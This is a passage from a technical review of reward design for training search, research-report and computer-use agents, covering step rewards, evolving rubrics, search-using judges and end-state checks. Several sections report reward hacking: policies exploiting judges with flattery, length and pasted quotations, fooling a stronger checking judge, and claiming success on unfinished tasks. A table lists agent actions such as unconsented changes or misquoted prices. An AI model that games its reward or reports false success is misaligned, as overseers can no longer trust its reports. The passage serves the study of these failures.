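Step rewards mostly did not show their expected advantage over outcome rewards. The outcome reward came first in three of the five settings and averaged 44.4 over all five, the same as GiGPO, while Tree-GRPO averaged 42.6 and IGPO 38.7.

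The exact ranking means little, though. In the fourth setting, Tree-GRPO came first with 32 questions per batch. With 64, the outcome reward's score rose to 44.9, the highest, and Tree-GRPO's fell to 38.3, the lowest. Changing the batch size moved the scores by more than most of the gaps in the table.

IGPO has the most erratic results of the four. Zhao and colleagues suggest that its signal is useful only if the model is good enough at using what it has just read, which would explain the poor result with the base model, which has no chat training. IGPO nearly matched the outcome reward with Qwen3-8B, and it came first when they removed the training questions that the original Wikipedia copy could not answer.

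The trained agents also searched differently. On 2,000 further questions, Zhao and colleagues compared each trained model's queries with those the untrained model would have written at the same point. After outcome-only training, queries found fewer of the supporting documents than the untrained model's did (37% against 42%), but they also returned fewer documents that the agent had already seen. GiGPO's queries found more of the supporting documents than the untrained model's (50% against 40%), but its agent searched the least. Zhao and colleagues attribute the low number of searches to discounting, which gives more credit to actions near the end of a rollout and so favours short rollouts. IGPO's agent averaged three searches per question, against two with the outcome reward, and 40% of the documents it retrieved were repeats. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the step rewards dominating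 the update when the answer is wrong.

A later comparison contradicts these results. In *Search-G1*, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained each method with four random seeds, and both IGPO and GiGPO beat Search-R1 on all four of their question sets, with 3B and 7B models. At 7B, IGPO averaged 0.399, GiGPO 0.376 and Search-R1 0.344. Their version of Search-R1 also gave a bonus for answering without a search, so it wasn't a pure outcome reward. They too used the incomplete copy of Wikipedia, but this probably doesn't explain the gap, because IGPO and GiGPO led the outcome reward by less than one point when Zhao and colleagues trained and tested on that copy. The two studies' results for IGPO conflict even on the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Using four seeds is an advantage, but Cheng and colleagues were comparing other methods with their own, whereas Zhao and colleagues had no method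 to promote. Developers can't yet count on a gain from these methods.

### Using a record of the route

A list of evidence documents or a reference path might help more than GiGPO or Tree-GRPO, because it contains information that the final outcome doesn't. Zhao and colleagues didn't test using such a list or path.

Xia and colleagues report that their path reward raised average accuracy from Search-R1's 39.6 to 47.3 with a 7B model, and from 33.6 to 41.5 with a 3B model. The comparison probably exaggerates the gain. They count a response as correct if it contains the reference answer anywhere, but their scores for untrained 7B baselines are identical to the exact-match scores that Jin and colleagues published. If Search-R1's 39.6 is also an exact-match score, some of the gain comes from more lenient grading. The effect could be large, since Search-R1 scored much higher when graded by a judge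 model than by exact match.

The comparisons between versions of Search-P1 are more convincing because the grading is presumably the same throughout. Removing the reference path lowered accuracy from 47.3 to 42.0, and removing the score for the agent's own plan lowered it to 44.2. Beyond a certain point, putting more weight on the path kept improving path scores but reduced accuracy, so the policy was learning to satisfy the path judge at the expense of the answer.

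Huang and colleagues tested both what should earn credit and which part of a rollout should receive it. They trained a 4B Qwen model with five rollouts per question. In one version, they added a quarter of the final coverage to the reward for the whole rollout. In another, they compared each search's gain in coverage with the other rollouts' gains at the same step, and added the result only to the advantage of that search query's text. The table gives average F1 scores on seven question sets.

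| Reward in training | F1 |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 51.25 |
| Coverage, credited to the whole rollout | 52.64 |
| Coverage, credited to the search that raised it | 54.34 |
| Coverage, with credit shuffled between rollouts | 52.22 |
| Reference answer appears in the results, credited to the search | 53.51 |

Shuffling kept the amount of credit the same but often gave it to the wrong search, and it removed about two thirds of the gain. This is good evidence that crediting the right action matters. The method in the last row may be the most useful to developers. It produced almost three quarters of the gain and requires no annotated evidence, because it checks whether a retrieved document contains the reference answer.

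Most of the gain from the search credit came from groups whose rollouts had different answer scores. A common argument for step rewards is that they provide a signal when every rollout in a group fails, but that was a small part of the benefit here. When Huang and colleagues kept the search credit only in groups with tied answer scores, the gain shrank from 3.09 points to 0.82. When they removed it from those groups and kept it elsewhere, the gain was still 2.77.

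The trained policy found more evidence but didn't clearly use it better. On 1,200 other questions, average coverage rose from 27.5% to 32.0%, but at a given level of coverage the answers were about as good as before. The study covers only one small model, and the developers had looked at results on the same seven question sets while designing the method. A gain of 3 points is also smaller than some of the swings Zhao and colleagues saw when they changed the batch size.

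### Charging for searches

*PiCA* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) shows how subtracting from the reward for each search, to save time and money, can fail. The paper compares three rewards: F1 alone, F1 with a penalty for searching, and F1 with both the penalty and a step reward. In the full method, the penalty starts at the third search and grows with each further one.

With the penalty and no step reward, the policy improved faster during the first 40 training steps because it produced fewer long rollouts that would have failed anyway. But its outputs kept getting shorter, and performance collapsed after about step 100. Each search adds a certain and immediate penalty, but it may not help, and any benefit comes only with the answer.

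The step reward prevented the collapse. A separate 3B model, trained on about 60,000 labelled rollouts, predicts the probability that a rollout will end in a correct answer. The reward for each search is the change in the logarithm of this prediction, so a useful search can offset its penalty immediately. As with the probability of "Salzach", the intermediate values cancel, so the policy can't collect extra reward by padding the rollout. With a 7B model, the full method had an average exact-match score of 0.426, against 0.385 for Search-R1 and 0.417 for the best competing step reward. Liu and colleagues did not show a run with the step reward and no penalty, so it is unclear whether the penalty helped.

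A safer penalty applies only to correct answers. In Search-G1, a correct rollout with more than one search loses a small fixed amount of reward, however many searches it makes. Any correct answer still earns more than any wrong one, so the policy never gains by giving up early. Training the 7B agent without this penalty increased searches from 2.5 to 3.1 per question on one set of multi-step questions and lowered its exact-match score from 0.475 to 0.449.

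### Rewarding reliance on evidence

An agent can find the right document and then answer from memory. Its answer may be correct, but a reader who checks the search results would wrongly think it came from the document.

One remedy is a citation reward, which developers also use for long reports. The simplest version is the share of the supporting documents that the answer cites. *CTRL-RAG* (Tan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) points out that formatting mistakes make this reward noisy. It is also easy to exploit. If 3 of 30 documents support the answer, citing all 30 earns the full reward. The formula also doesn't check whether the cited text supports the claim.

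Another remedy is to reward faithful reasoning. *Beyond Correctness* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) measured how faithfully a released 7B Search-R1 model reasoned on HotpotQA. Its queries followed from the reasoning before them 82% of the time, its reasoning after a search used the results 56% of the time, and its final answer appeared in the preceding reasoning 77% of the time. Training with a format reward made the model much less likely to use the results. On Natural Questions, the rate fell from 69% to 24%, even though the exact-match score rose slightly, from 0.480 to 0.488. The model trained with the format reward often searched again without discussing what it had found.

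Zhou and colleagues then trained a 14B judge model to score the use of results and added its score to the exact-match reward with a weight of 0.05. Across seven question sets, the measured use of results rose from 0.608 to 0.697 and exact match rose from 0.431 to 0.447. Three further runs had exact-match scores between 0.442 and 0.446, so that gain is small but seems real. The gain in the use of results is less certain, because the same judge provided the reward and measured the improvement.

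The timing of this reward mattered. Zhou and colleagues introduced it gradually after the first pass through the training data. When they applied it from the start, the use of results reached 0.766 but exact match was only 0.433. They call this reward hacking, although the policy lost only the accuracy gain seen with gradual introduction and was still as accurate as one trained on exact match alone.

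Written reasoning can mention a document that had no influence on the answer. Tan and colleagues test for influence by removing the document. Their method gives the model a fixed set of documents, so it trains reading and not searching. After the model has written a response y, the software computes the probability of that same response with all the documents present, and again with each supporting document left out. Let d be the one whose removal lowers the probability most. Then

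E = ln P(y | all documents) − ln P(y | all documents except d)

If a response has a probability of 0.60 with all the documents and 0.03 without the page on Salzburg, E is ln 20, about 3.0. If the model already knew the answer and the probability falls only to 0.55, E is about 0.09. The reward is E divided by the square root of the response's length, or zero if E is below a threshold. Without this division, the policy wrote long, repetitive responses until it hit the length limit, because every extra word copied from the documents added to E. Dividing by the full length kept responses from growing at all and slowed learning.

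This reward needs no reference answer, but it needs labels showing which documents support the answer. Tan and colleagues tried it on models with 8 and 30 billion parameters, with and without written reasoning. In all four settings, average accuracy was 0.2 to 2.7 points higher than with a reward for correct answers.

But the likelihood reward can also favor what the researchers call "faithfully wrong" responses, which confidently repeat an error in a document. The researchers therefore also tested multiplying the reward by a correctness score. This gave the best average in three of the four settings, but it meant they needed a reference answer again. The likelihood reward also gives a model no credit for knowing that a document is mistaken, and the extra probability calculations slow down training.

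A reward for reliance alone has another drawback for search agents, since it also rewards searches when the model could have answered without them. Cheng and colleagues therefore multiply the estimated probability that deleting the retrieved passages would change the answer by the estimated probability that the model could not have answered without searching. A correct answer after a search earns a bonus proportional to this product, while a correct answer without a search earns a bonus when the model seems to know the answer already.

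Running both tests on every rollout would be slow, so small predictors estimate the results from the model's internal activity. The predictors go out of date as the policy changes. At first, the 3B model's predictor had 87% accuracy at picking out which of two answers depended on the evidence, but by training step 150 this had fallen to 59%, close to chance. Cheng and colleagues therefore rerun the deletion tests and refit the predictors every 25 steps, which kept accuracy at 88%.

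## Long reports without a reference: evolving checklists in DR Tulu

Suppose a town council asks an agent whether to replace its street lights with LEDs. A useful report would run to several pages, and two good reports could recommend opposite things. There is no reference answer, or list of documents the agent should find. For requests like this, developers can use a rubric, a weighted checklist that a judge model applies to the finished report. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) trained an open research agent with 8 billion parameters on rubrics that change during training.

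### What a rubric adds to a list of facts

Each criterion has a weight w, and the judge gives the report a score s of 0, 0.5 or 1 on it. The reward is

score = Σ wᵢ sᵢ / Σ (positive wᵢ)

This is the formula for nuggets, except that criteria describing faults have negative weights. Only positive weights count in the denominator, so a report that meets every positive criterion and has none of the faults scores 1, and a very bad report can score below 0. Here is a possible rubric for the street-light report, with illustrative weights:

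| Criterion | Weight | Judge's score | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that LEDs use about half the electricity of sodium lamps | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weighs the savings against the cost of replacement | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Covers objections about glare and wildlife | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Repeats manufacturers' claims without checking them | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

The credits add up to 1.5 and the positive weights to 2.5, so the score is 0.6. Without the fault it would be 0.8.

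The first criterion states a fact, so it is a nugget. The others concern depth, balance and care with evidence, which matter in a report but leave more to the judge's discretion. Shao and colleagues similarly distinguish assertive criteria, which state specific content ("mention benchmarks A and B"), from descriptive ones, which only name a topic ("discuss benchmarks"). A report can satisfy a descriptive criterion with a superficial mention or an invented fact. Only 22% of the criteria a language model wrote from memory were assertive, compared with 56% of those it wrote from search results.

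In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi report, policies did worse when the rubrics used to train them were written without reference answers. They scored 32.0 on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, compared with 35.9 when the rubrics were written with reference answers. In DR Tulu, information from searches is meant to make up for the missing reference.

### Rewriting the checklist during training

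Before training starts, software runs a search on each question and gives the top ten results to a language model, which writes the first criteria. (About 4,000 of the 9,000 training questions came with rubrics already, and the researchers used those.) The first criteria stay in place throughout. Each time a question comes up in training, the following happens:

1. The policy produces eight rollouts, each with its own searches and report.
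2. A rubric writer, GPT-4.1, reads the question, the eight rollouts with their search results, and the current criteria. It writes up to five new criteria, or none if the list already covers the differences. Positive criteria describe a strength or a relevant fact that the list lacks, and negative ones describe a fault.
3. A judge, GPT-4.1-mini, scores every report on every criterion, and the totals go into the reward.
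4. The software removes any added criterion on which all eight reports scored the same. It ranks the remaining additions by the standard deviation of their scores and keeps the top five for next time.

A training step covers 32 questions, so each question came up about 14 times in the 4,000 steps of the final run.

Removing a criterion on which every report scores the same loses nothing at that moment, because it added the same amount to every report's reward. Ranking criteria by the standard deviation of their scores favours those that about half the reports meet. With eight reports, the standard deviation is 0.5 if four meet a criterion and 0.33 if only one does.

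But the criteria whose scores vary most aren't always the most important. A crucial fact that only one report found ranks below a point of style that divides the reports evenly. The software also drops a negative criterion once no report has the fault, because all eight score 0 on it. The fault could then return and remain until the writer notices it again.

The rubric writer has more information than the policy had when it wrote any one report. If one of eight rollouts finds a study of insects around LED lamps, the writer can add the study to the criteria, and the other seven reports lose credit for missing it. Comparing the reports also reveals differences in quality that would be hard to list in advance. Because the writer's advantage comes from this information, the writer doesn't, in principle, need to be a stronger model than the policy.

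Shao and colleagues tested this by replacing both GPT models with Qwen3-8B, the model DR Tulu started from. After 1,000 steps, the average benchmark score had risen from 53.9 to 58.3, compared with 59.6 for the run with the GPT models. Qwen3-8B wrote the checklists from the final reports alone, because the searches didn't fit in its context, so it is unclear how much including the searches matters.

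The extra information in the checklist is limited to what the first search or one of the rollouts found, or what its writer remembers.

### Copied sources and stray code

DR Tulu's policy also gets smaller rewards for format, for searching up to three times, and for citations. For the citation reward, a judge model checks whether each claim's cited passage supports it. The surest way to pass this check is to copy the passage word for word, since a passage always supports itself. The policy can therefore earn a high citation score by stringing together quotations, even if they don't answer the question well.

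Shao and colleagues give this copying as an example of what a negative criterion can suppress. When the same sentences appear in the search results and in the reports, the criterion writer adds a criterion against pasting them. Reports in the policy's own words then score higher than the copied ones. This works only while some of the eight rollouts don't copy. If all eight copied equally, they would get the same score on the criterion, and the software would remove it.

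To demonstrate the mechanism on a different fault, the DR Tulu researchers trained a model on a single request, for a survey of retrieval-augmented generation. They started with one criterion, that the report should mention the first paper on the method. Some of the outputs were Python programs that supposedly generated the survey, and the fixed criterion did nothing to discourage them. With evolving criteria, the rubric writer added negative criteria about irrelevant code, and the programs became rarer. The starting rubric was deliberately minimal, so the experiment shows that the mechanism can work but not how much it helps in ordinary training.

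### Results

The model first learned to imitate about 16,000 rollouts, most of them by GPT-5, and then trained on rubric rewards for 70 days, using about 27,000 GPU-hours. The table gives scores on four benchmarks that use human-written or human-checked rubrics. SQAv2 covers scientific literature, and ResearchQA covers academic questions from many fields. Tongyi DeepResearch is an open agent with 30 billion parameters.

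| Agent | SQAv2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1-7B | 22.2 | −0.1 | 27.9 | 9.5 | 14.9 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 46.5 | 46.2 | 66.7 | 40.6 | 50.0 |
| DR Tulu after imitation | 72.3 | 38.1 | 68.5 | 39.0 | 53.9 |
| DR Tulu after rubric training | 88.3 | 52.8 | 75.7 | 45.4 | 65.6 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 79.6 | 53.8 | 79.2 | 46.9 | 64.9 |

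Rubric training raised the average score by 11.7 points, with gains on all four benchmarks. As expected, Search-R1, which was trained to give two-word answers, wrote poor reports and averaged 14.9. The reward explains only part of the gap between it and DR Tulu. Before rubric training, imitation had already raised the average for Qwen3-8B with search tools from 31.9 to 53.9. SQAv2 also gives half its marks for citations, which Search-R1 doesn't produce.

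DR Tulu's average is slightly higher than that of OpenAI's much more expensive agent, but only because DR Tulu did better on SQAv2. OpenAI's agent scored higher on the other three benchmarks, although two of its scores come from samples of 100 questions.

The SQAv2 result also makes it harder to tell which reward produced the gains. The score is the average of four measures, and the citation reward trains directly for two of them, citation precision and citation recall. Precision rose from 65.3 to 90.5 and recall from 51.6 to 71.6, which together account for 11.3 of the 16 points gained.

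Shao and colleagues argue that the rubric was responsible, because when they continued one run from step 650 to step 1,300, the average was 60.6 with the citation reward and 61.2 without it. But by step 650 the citation reward had stopped improving, and the policy had already had most of the benefit from it. In the main run, they turned that reward off at step 650 and had to turn it on again at step 3,350 because the citations had got worse. The rubric's contribution is clearer on the other three benchmarks, whose overall scores don't include citations and rose by between 6.4 and 14.7 points.

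### Fixed or evolving, from memory or from search

Shao and colleagues compared ways of writing criteria by training an earlier version of the model on scientific questions for 500 steps, using fixed rubrics.

| Criteria | SQAv2 | Mean of the other three | Mean of all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 73.4 | 48.5 | 54.7 |
| One general rubric for every question | 80.6 | 46.2 | 54.8 |
| Written for each question from memory | 83.2 | 46.3 | 55.6 |
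| Written for each question from search results | 82.8 | 48.0 | 56.7 |

Criteria from search results did best overall, but only by 1.1 points over criteria from memory. Even the general rubric raised the SQAv2 score by 7 points, which suggests that much of the gain there came from the citation reward. On the other benchmarks, none of the fixed rubrics improved the average in 500 steps, though the search-based one lowered it the least. Some of these scores changed only after much longer training.

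In a 2,500-step comparison, adding evolving criteria to the fixed search-based ones improved the average by up to 2 points, and the gap widened as training went on. This makes sense if new criteria matter more once the policy has satisfied the original ones. Still, the evolving criteria, which give the method its name, contributed a fairly small part of the total gain.

### Evidence first, question last: DeepRubric

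A rubric written for an existing question can miss important points, because the question doesn't reveal what evidence exists. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore collect the evidence first, then derive the question and the criteria from it.

The software picks a topic from Wikipedia or a collection of scientific papers. A language model divides it into subquestions, retrieves documents for each, and keeps only the subquestions that the documents can help answer. It divides these again, to a maximum depth of three, which produces a tree of about 55 subquestions. For street lighting, the most specific subquestions might be about electricity use, insects and replacement costs. The model then works back up the tree and writes one research question that covers the selected material, along with about seven criteria. About 58% of the criteria are factual and tied to particular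 documents, and the rest concern comparison, synthesis or reasoning.

A second model, GPT-5.1, checks that the evidence supports the criteria and that the question asks for what the criteria reward. It revised 91.5% of the examples, dropped 7.9% and left 0.6% unchanged. The first drafts were evidently rough, but skipping this check lowered the trained agent's average score by only 1.5 points.

The criteria stay fixed during training. DeepRubric's agent, which also started from Qwen3-8B, averaged 68.3 on the three benchmarks other than HealthBench after 140 steps and about 750 GPU-hours. Zhu and colleagues compare this with a DR Tulu checkpoint at step 1,900, which averaged 68.2 after about 9,700 GPU-hours. The finished DR Tulu averaged 69.8 on the same three benchmarks.

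Better criteria may not explain all of the saving. DeepRubric trained for about a thirteenth as many steps as DR Tulu, but it used about 64 questions per step, twice as many, so it trained on about a seventh as many questions overall. Its agent also searched a local collection during training, while DR Tulu's training was repeatedly delayed by request limits on online search services.

A more controlled test kept DeepRubric's questions and changed only the criteria. After 75 steps, the agent averaged 67.1 with criteria from the tree, 64.8 with criteria written from memory and 63.3 with criteria written after a search on the question. Searching first therefore led to a lower score than writing from memory, the reverse of the result in DR Tulu's experiment. The gaps are small enough that chance could explain the disagreement. Alternatively, a single search on a broad question may return only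 part of the evidence and narrow the criteria to that part.

This test favours the tree, because the model wrote each question to fit it. Questions from real users come without a tree, so DeepRubric can produce training tasks whose criteria match the question, but it does not solve the problem of grading a report on an arbitrary request. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their questions reflect what is in the two collections and may not reflect what people ask.

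### A judge that does its own research: OpenReward

*OPENREWARD* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the judge search tools instead of a checklist. The judge, a 7B Qwen model, receives a question and two answers. It can search Wikipedia, scientific papers and medical abstracts for evidence before choosing the better answer.

Training such a judge requires pairs of answers where the better one is known. The researchers had a language model write a question from a document, then answer it once with the document and once without. They treated the answer written with the document as the better one, which gave them 27,000 training pairs without human labels.

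The judge was trained with GRPO and earned reward for a correct verdict, plus a bonus for choosing suitable tools if the verdict was correct. Without the bonus, it stopped searching and guessed. When it could earn the bonus even with a wrong verdict, it searched far too much.

The judge was right on 91.3% of new pairs made in the same way. GPT-4o with search tools scored 62.8%, and another 7B judge trained on the same pairs but without tools scored 68.0%, so searching helped. However, the judge may sometimes find the document behind the better answer, which would make these pairs easier to judge than two reports by competing agents. On two general benchmarks, the judge averaged 78.5%, about the same as a rival with no search tools (78.1%), though the rival had trained on many more examples.

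High accuracy on pairs does not guarantee a good training reward, either. Gupta and Joshi cite a checklist judge that was less accurate than specialised reward models on one of those two benchmarks but produced better policies. Hu and colleagues used their judge to select preferred answers for a model to learn from, which improved scores on knowledge tests. They did not use it to reward an agent as it wrote reports. Doing so could require many searches, because comparing eight reports with one another takes 28 verdicts, each with its own searches. DR Tulu avoids these extra searches by reusing the ones the policy has already made.

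### Checking the chain of citations

Rubrics can also be useful when there is a reference answer. An agent may guess "Salzach", or find it by following only part of the question, and an outcome reward treats this the same as a well-supported answer. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, turn the parts of the question into criteria and require citations for each. For the river question, the criteria are:

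- the composer wrote *The Magic Flute*;
- the composer was born in the birthplace;
- the river runs through the birthplace.

A judge model first checks that the final response names everything a criterion refers to. It then checks that the cited pages support the criterion with those names filled in. Finally, software checks that a chain of supported criteria connects the criterion to the final answer. Suppose a response names Mozart, Salzburg and the Salzach, but cites no page showing that Mozart was born in Salzburg. The other two criteria have support, but only the one about the river is still connected to the final answer, so the rubric score is 1/3.

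The full reward is

reward = correct · (0.7 + 0.3 · rubric score)

Here "correct" is 1 or 0, and the rubric score is relative to the highest in the group. So a wrong answer gets zero reward, however good its citations are. The judge also reads at most 20 cited pages, so that the policy can't raise its reward by citing everything.

The table gives the average accuracy of a 4B agent on four search benchmarks.

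| Reward in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 28.7 |
| Correct answer and full rubric | 36.6 |
| The same, without the check for a connected chain | 31.9 |
| The same as the full method, with rubric credit for wrong answers too | 27.1 |

Without the connection check, the policy learned to find people and places that fitted individual statements but had nothing to do with its answer. Giving rubric credit for wrong answers removed the whole benefit. When few rollouts in a group are correct, a wrong answer with decent citations scores above the average and training reinforces it, much as token F1 can reinforce "Michelle Obama". DR Tulu can't prevent this by limiting rubric credit to correct answers, because a report on street lights has no correct answer.

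This training also helped with reports, although all the training questions had short answers. On DeepResearch Bench, a 30B agent scored 37.5 before reinforcement learning, 39.3 after training on correct answers alone and 42.0 with the citation rubric. Developers can evidently teach some report-writing skills using questions that have reference answers.

### Judge models in training and in testing

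As with KARL, judge models scored most of these reports in both training and testing, so the agents may have learned to write what judge models score highly, a possibility Shao and colleagues raise. A version of DR Tulu that skipped the imitation stage earned a higher reward in training than the normal version but did much worse on the benchmarks.

The judges make mistakes, mostly by giving undeserved credit. On scientific rubrics, Gupta and Joshi report that a weak judge had a false-positive rate of 19.8% and a false-negative rate of 4.4%.

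*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews earlier work reporting that policies exploit such judges with flattery, self-praise and length. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers planted eight biases in judges, and policies began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 steps. DR Tulu trained for much longer, at 4,000 steps.

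Testing with a different judge partly answers this objection. GPT-4.1-mini, DR Tulu's training judge, also scored ResearchQA, while Google's Gemini models scored SQAv2 and DeepResearch Bench. If the policy had mainly learned the quirks of its training judge, ResearchQA should show an unusually large gain. It gained 7.2 points, compared with 16.0 and 6.4 on the two benchmarks with Gemini judges. This is weak evidence against the simplest version of the objection, because the benchmarks also differ in other ways.

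But a second judge can share the first one's weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi also report that policies trained against reasoning judges learned to fool the stronger judge meant to check them, and won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing test.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes a more informative check. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family both grade the policy's answers to unfamiliar tasks. A gap between their scores that widens during training is a sign of hacking, while a constant gap may only mean that one judge is stricter. Tracking both judges' scores throughout DR Tulu's training would provide better evidence than its final scores.

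Even two perfect judges would miss a fault that the rubric doesn't mention, as in the medical runs of Mahmoud and colleagues. DR Tulu's results look better. Its answers to the SQAv2 questions became both more relevant and more complete, and its readability score on DeepResearch Bench rose by 2.9 points, though this was less than the 9.2-point rise in depth. Negative criteria may have helped, but these scores also come from judge models.

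### What people have checked

People have mostly contributed by writing criteria and checking judges. Experts wrote more than 2,500 criteria for *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), and the benchmark took over 2,800 hours of human work. Even leading research agents met less than 68% of the criteria on average, mainly because they missed implicit context or reasoned poorly about what they had found. Shao and colleagues took 47 questions about disease-causing gene variants from information that medical experts had compiled, but GPT-4.1 graded the answers.

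Zhang and colleagues checked their judge's work on ten rollouts by hand and found that it was right about 97.7% of the names and 95.1% of the criteria. Hu and colleagues had three volunteers rate 150 of their judge's verdicts on a three-point scale. The average rating for factual accuracy was 2.83, compared with 1.73 for a judge without search tools. Both checks used fixed sets of outputs, not outputs from a policy being trained against the judge.

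*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) comes closer to measuring what readers want. Its dataset contains pairs of reports on the same question, one that people accepted and one that they rejected. Before training begins, a rubric can be tested on whether it gives the accepted report the higher score. Shao and colleagues did not run a corresponding test on the trained agent, in which readers would choose between DR Tulu's reports from before and after rubric training without knowing which was which.

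## Computer and office tasks: one agent trained on both kinds of reward

An agent that operates a computer can change things such as a booking, a spreadsheet or a phone's settings. A program can check the results of some of these tasks but not others. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (ByteDance, September 2025) describes an agent trained on both kinds. The agent works from screenshots and acts by clicking, typing and scrolling, and it can also run terminal commands. It has 230 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active at a time.

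### Three scorers for one agent

In browser games, a short script reads the score, level and remaining lives from the running page, so computing the reward requires no judgement. For browsing questions, ByteDance has a target answer and GPT-4o compares the agent's answer with it, as with the search agents trained with a judge model. A language model made the clues in these questions vague so that the answers are hard to look up. In one question, the agent must name the record label that signed a band described only by its members' home towns, its talent agency and a guitarist's departure.

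The third kind covers general tasks on 690 websites. Vision-language models identified what each site can do and wrote tasks based on that. The tasks have no target answer or script, so UI-TARS-2 itself scores them. It is given the full text history of the rollout but only the last five screenshots, because more would not fit in its context, and it outputs a score for success. ByteDance trained it to do this with annotated examples and some reinforcement learning on single verdicts.

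For the main training, ByteDance trained a separate copy of the model in each domain, starting from the same checkpoint, and then took a weighted average of the copies' parameters. It chose this over combining the three rewards in one run because it considered joint training on such different tasks unstable and too expensive. Separate training also avoids having to decide how many points in a game are worth one completed web task.

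Reinforcement learning raised the agent's success rate from 43.0% to 47.5% on OSWorld, a set of 369 desktop tasks, and from 64.6% to 73.3% on AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks. Its average score in fifteen games, where 100 is human level, rose from 44 to 60. OSWorld checks results with hand-written scripts, so the gain there can't come only from the agent learning what its own scorer rewards. But the averaged model also contains what the other copies learned, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the self-scored tasks.

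### How accurate the scorer was

On 300 rollouts with human labels, the scorer reached an F1 of 83.8. Suppose 150 rollouts succeeded, and the scorer accepted 135 of them along with 37 of the 150 failures. Precision (the share of accepted rollouts that succeeded) would be 135/172, recall (the share of successes accepted) would be 135/150, and F1 would be about 84. J, the share of successes accepted minus the share of failures accepted, would be 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65, which is plenty for training if the errors are random.

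But if 72% of the rollouts had succeeded, a scorer that accepted everything would also have an F1 of about 84, and its J would be zero. ByteDance gives no such breakdown but says the false-positive rate was relatively high. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also points out that a judge model's errors are not random.

Training still worked. Rewards and benchmark scores rose together, and a manual inspection of the rewards found no substantial hacking. ByteDance argues that a failed rollout still contains many correct steps, so a false positive mostly reinforces good actions. This argument is weak, because real successes contain the same correct steps and earn reward anyway. A false positive adds reward for the mistake, and often for a claim that the task is done. A simpler explanation is that J was well above zero.

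Later evidence suggests that the claim of success is the main danger. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OSReward*, had annotators label 1,019 rollouts on websites, phones and desktops, and gave 27 judge models nearly the same input as ByteDance's scorer. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, classified 89.7% of the rollouts correctly, but only 69.7% of 284 hard cases, mostly ones that had divided the annotators. About 70% of the hard cases had failed, so rejecting all of them would have done equally well. The average judge classified 52% of the hard cases correctly.

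In two thirds of their errors, the judges accepted an unfinished task. They relied mainly on the agent's own account of what it had done. Removing the text of the agent's reasoning and actions changed 22.7% of verdicts, while choosing different screenshots changed 5 to 7%, no more than running the same judge twice. In training, the policy writes the agent's account, so it could earn more reward by ending every rollout with a confident claim of success.

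Adding judges barely helps, because they tend to misjudge the same rollouts. A majority vote of the top three was about one point better than the best single judge. Training a judge helps more. When Sun and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on verdicts that several strong judges agreed on, the share of failures it caught rose from 59.9% to 86.0%. Grading the 51,200 rollouts of a modest training run would cost about $68 with this model and $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8.

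Another option is to hide the agent's account from the judge. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, trained an earlier UI-TARS agent with a separate Qwen model that saw only the instruction and the final screenshot. The agent's text can't sway this judge, but the judge also misses anything that is no longer on the screen. They measured its error rates on other tasks and used them to correct the reward:

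corrected reward = (verdict − false-positive rate) / J

With a false-positive rate of 10% and a J of 0.7, an accepted rollout gets a reward of 0.9/0.7, or 1.29, and a rejected one gets −0.1/0.7, or −0.14. Over many rollouts, the reward averages 1 for real successes and 0 for failures. The table gives success rates in percent for agents trained separately for each operating system.

| Benchmark | Before training | Plain verdict as reward | Corrected reward |
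|---|---|---|---|
| macOSWorld | 8.4 | 14.9 | 20.3 |
| Windows Agent Arena | 33.1 | 35.7 | 44.2 |
| OSWorld | 28.3 | 41.8 | 43.2 |

The plain verdicts were enough to improve the agent. The extra gain from the correction is harder to explain, because with fixed error rates the correction only shifts and rescales the reward. GRPO would undo that change completely. Sumyk and Kosovan used PPO, in which the scale of the reward can affect the size of the updates, so a different learning rate might have worked just as well.

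False positives can also ruin training. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a vision-language model rewarded an agent during a simulated assembly task and often reported success too early. The agent learned to collect these rewards without ever completing the assembly.

### Comparing end states

Some programs check an agent's work by comparing the final records or files with an expected state, so a confident closing message has no effect on the result. *τ-bench* specifies the changes a correct agent would make to the database and uses them to determine the expected state.

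Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to move a flight from 12 to 14 May and keep the checked bag. The change costs $25, and the airline's rules require the customer's consent first. The expected record has the new date, one bag and a $25 charge.

| What the agent does | Record matches? | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Gets consent and makes the change | yes | yes |
| Claims to have made the change, but hasn't | no | no |
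| Makes the change but loses the bag | no | no |
| Makes the change without asking for consent | yes | no |
| Changes a stranger's flight first, then restores it | yes | no |
| Makes the change and tells the customer it was free | yes | no |
| Cancels, then rebooks under a new booking number | no | arguably |

The comparison catches false claims and lasting side effects, and it accepts any conversation that leads to the right record, but it misses anything that leaves no trace in the record. *τ-bench* partly addresses the false statement about the price by requiring certain strings in the agent's messages. In one task about a returned order, these are "54.04" and "41.64". But if the required string were "25", a message quoting $125 would pass. According to *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), most tasks in practice leave such extra checks out of the main reward, and checking the end state alone does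 not measure efficiency or the quality of the interaction.

In tasks where the rules forbid what the customer wants, the expected state is the same as the starting state, so an agent that does nothing gets the full reward.

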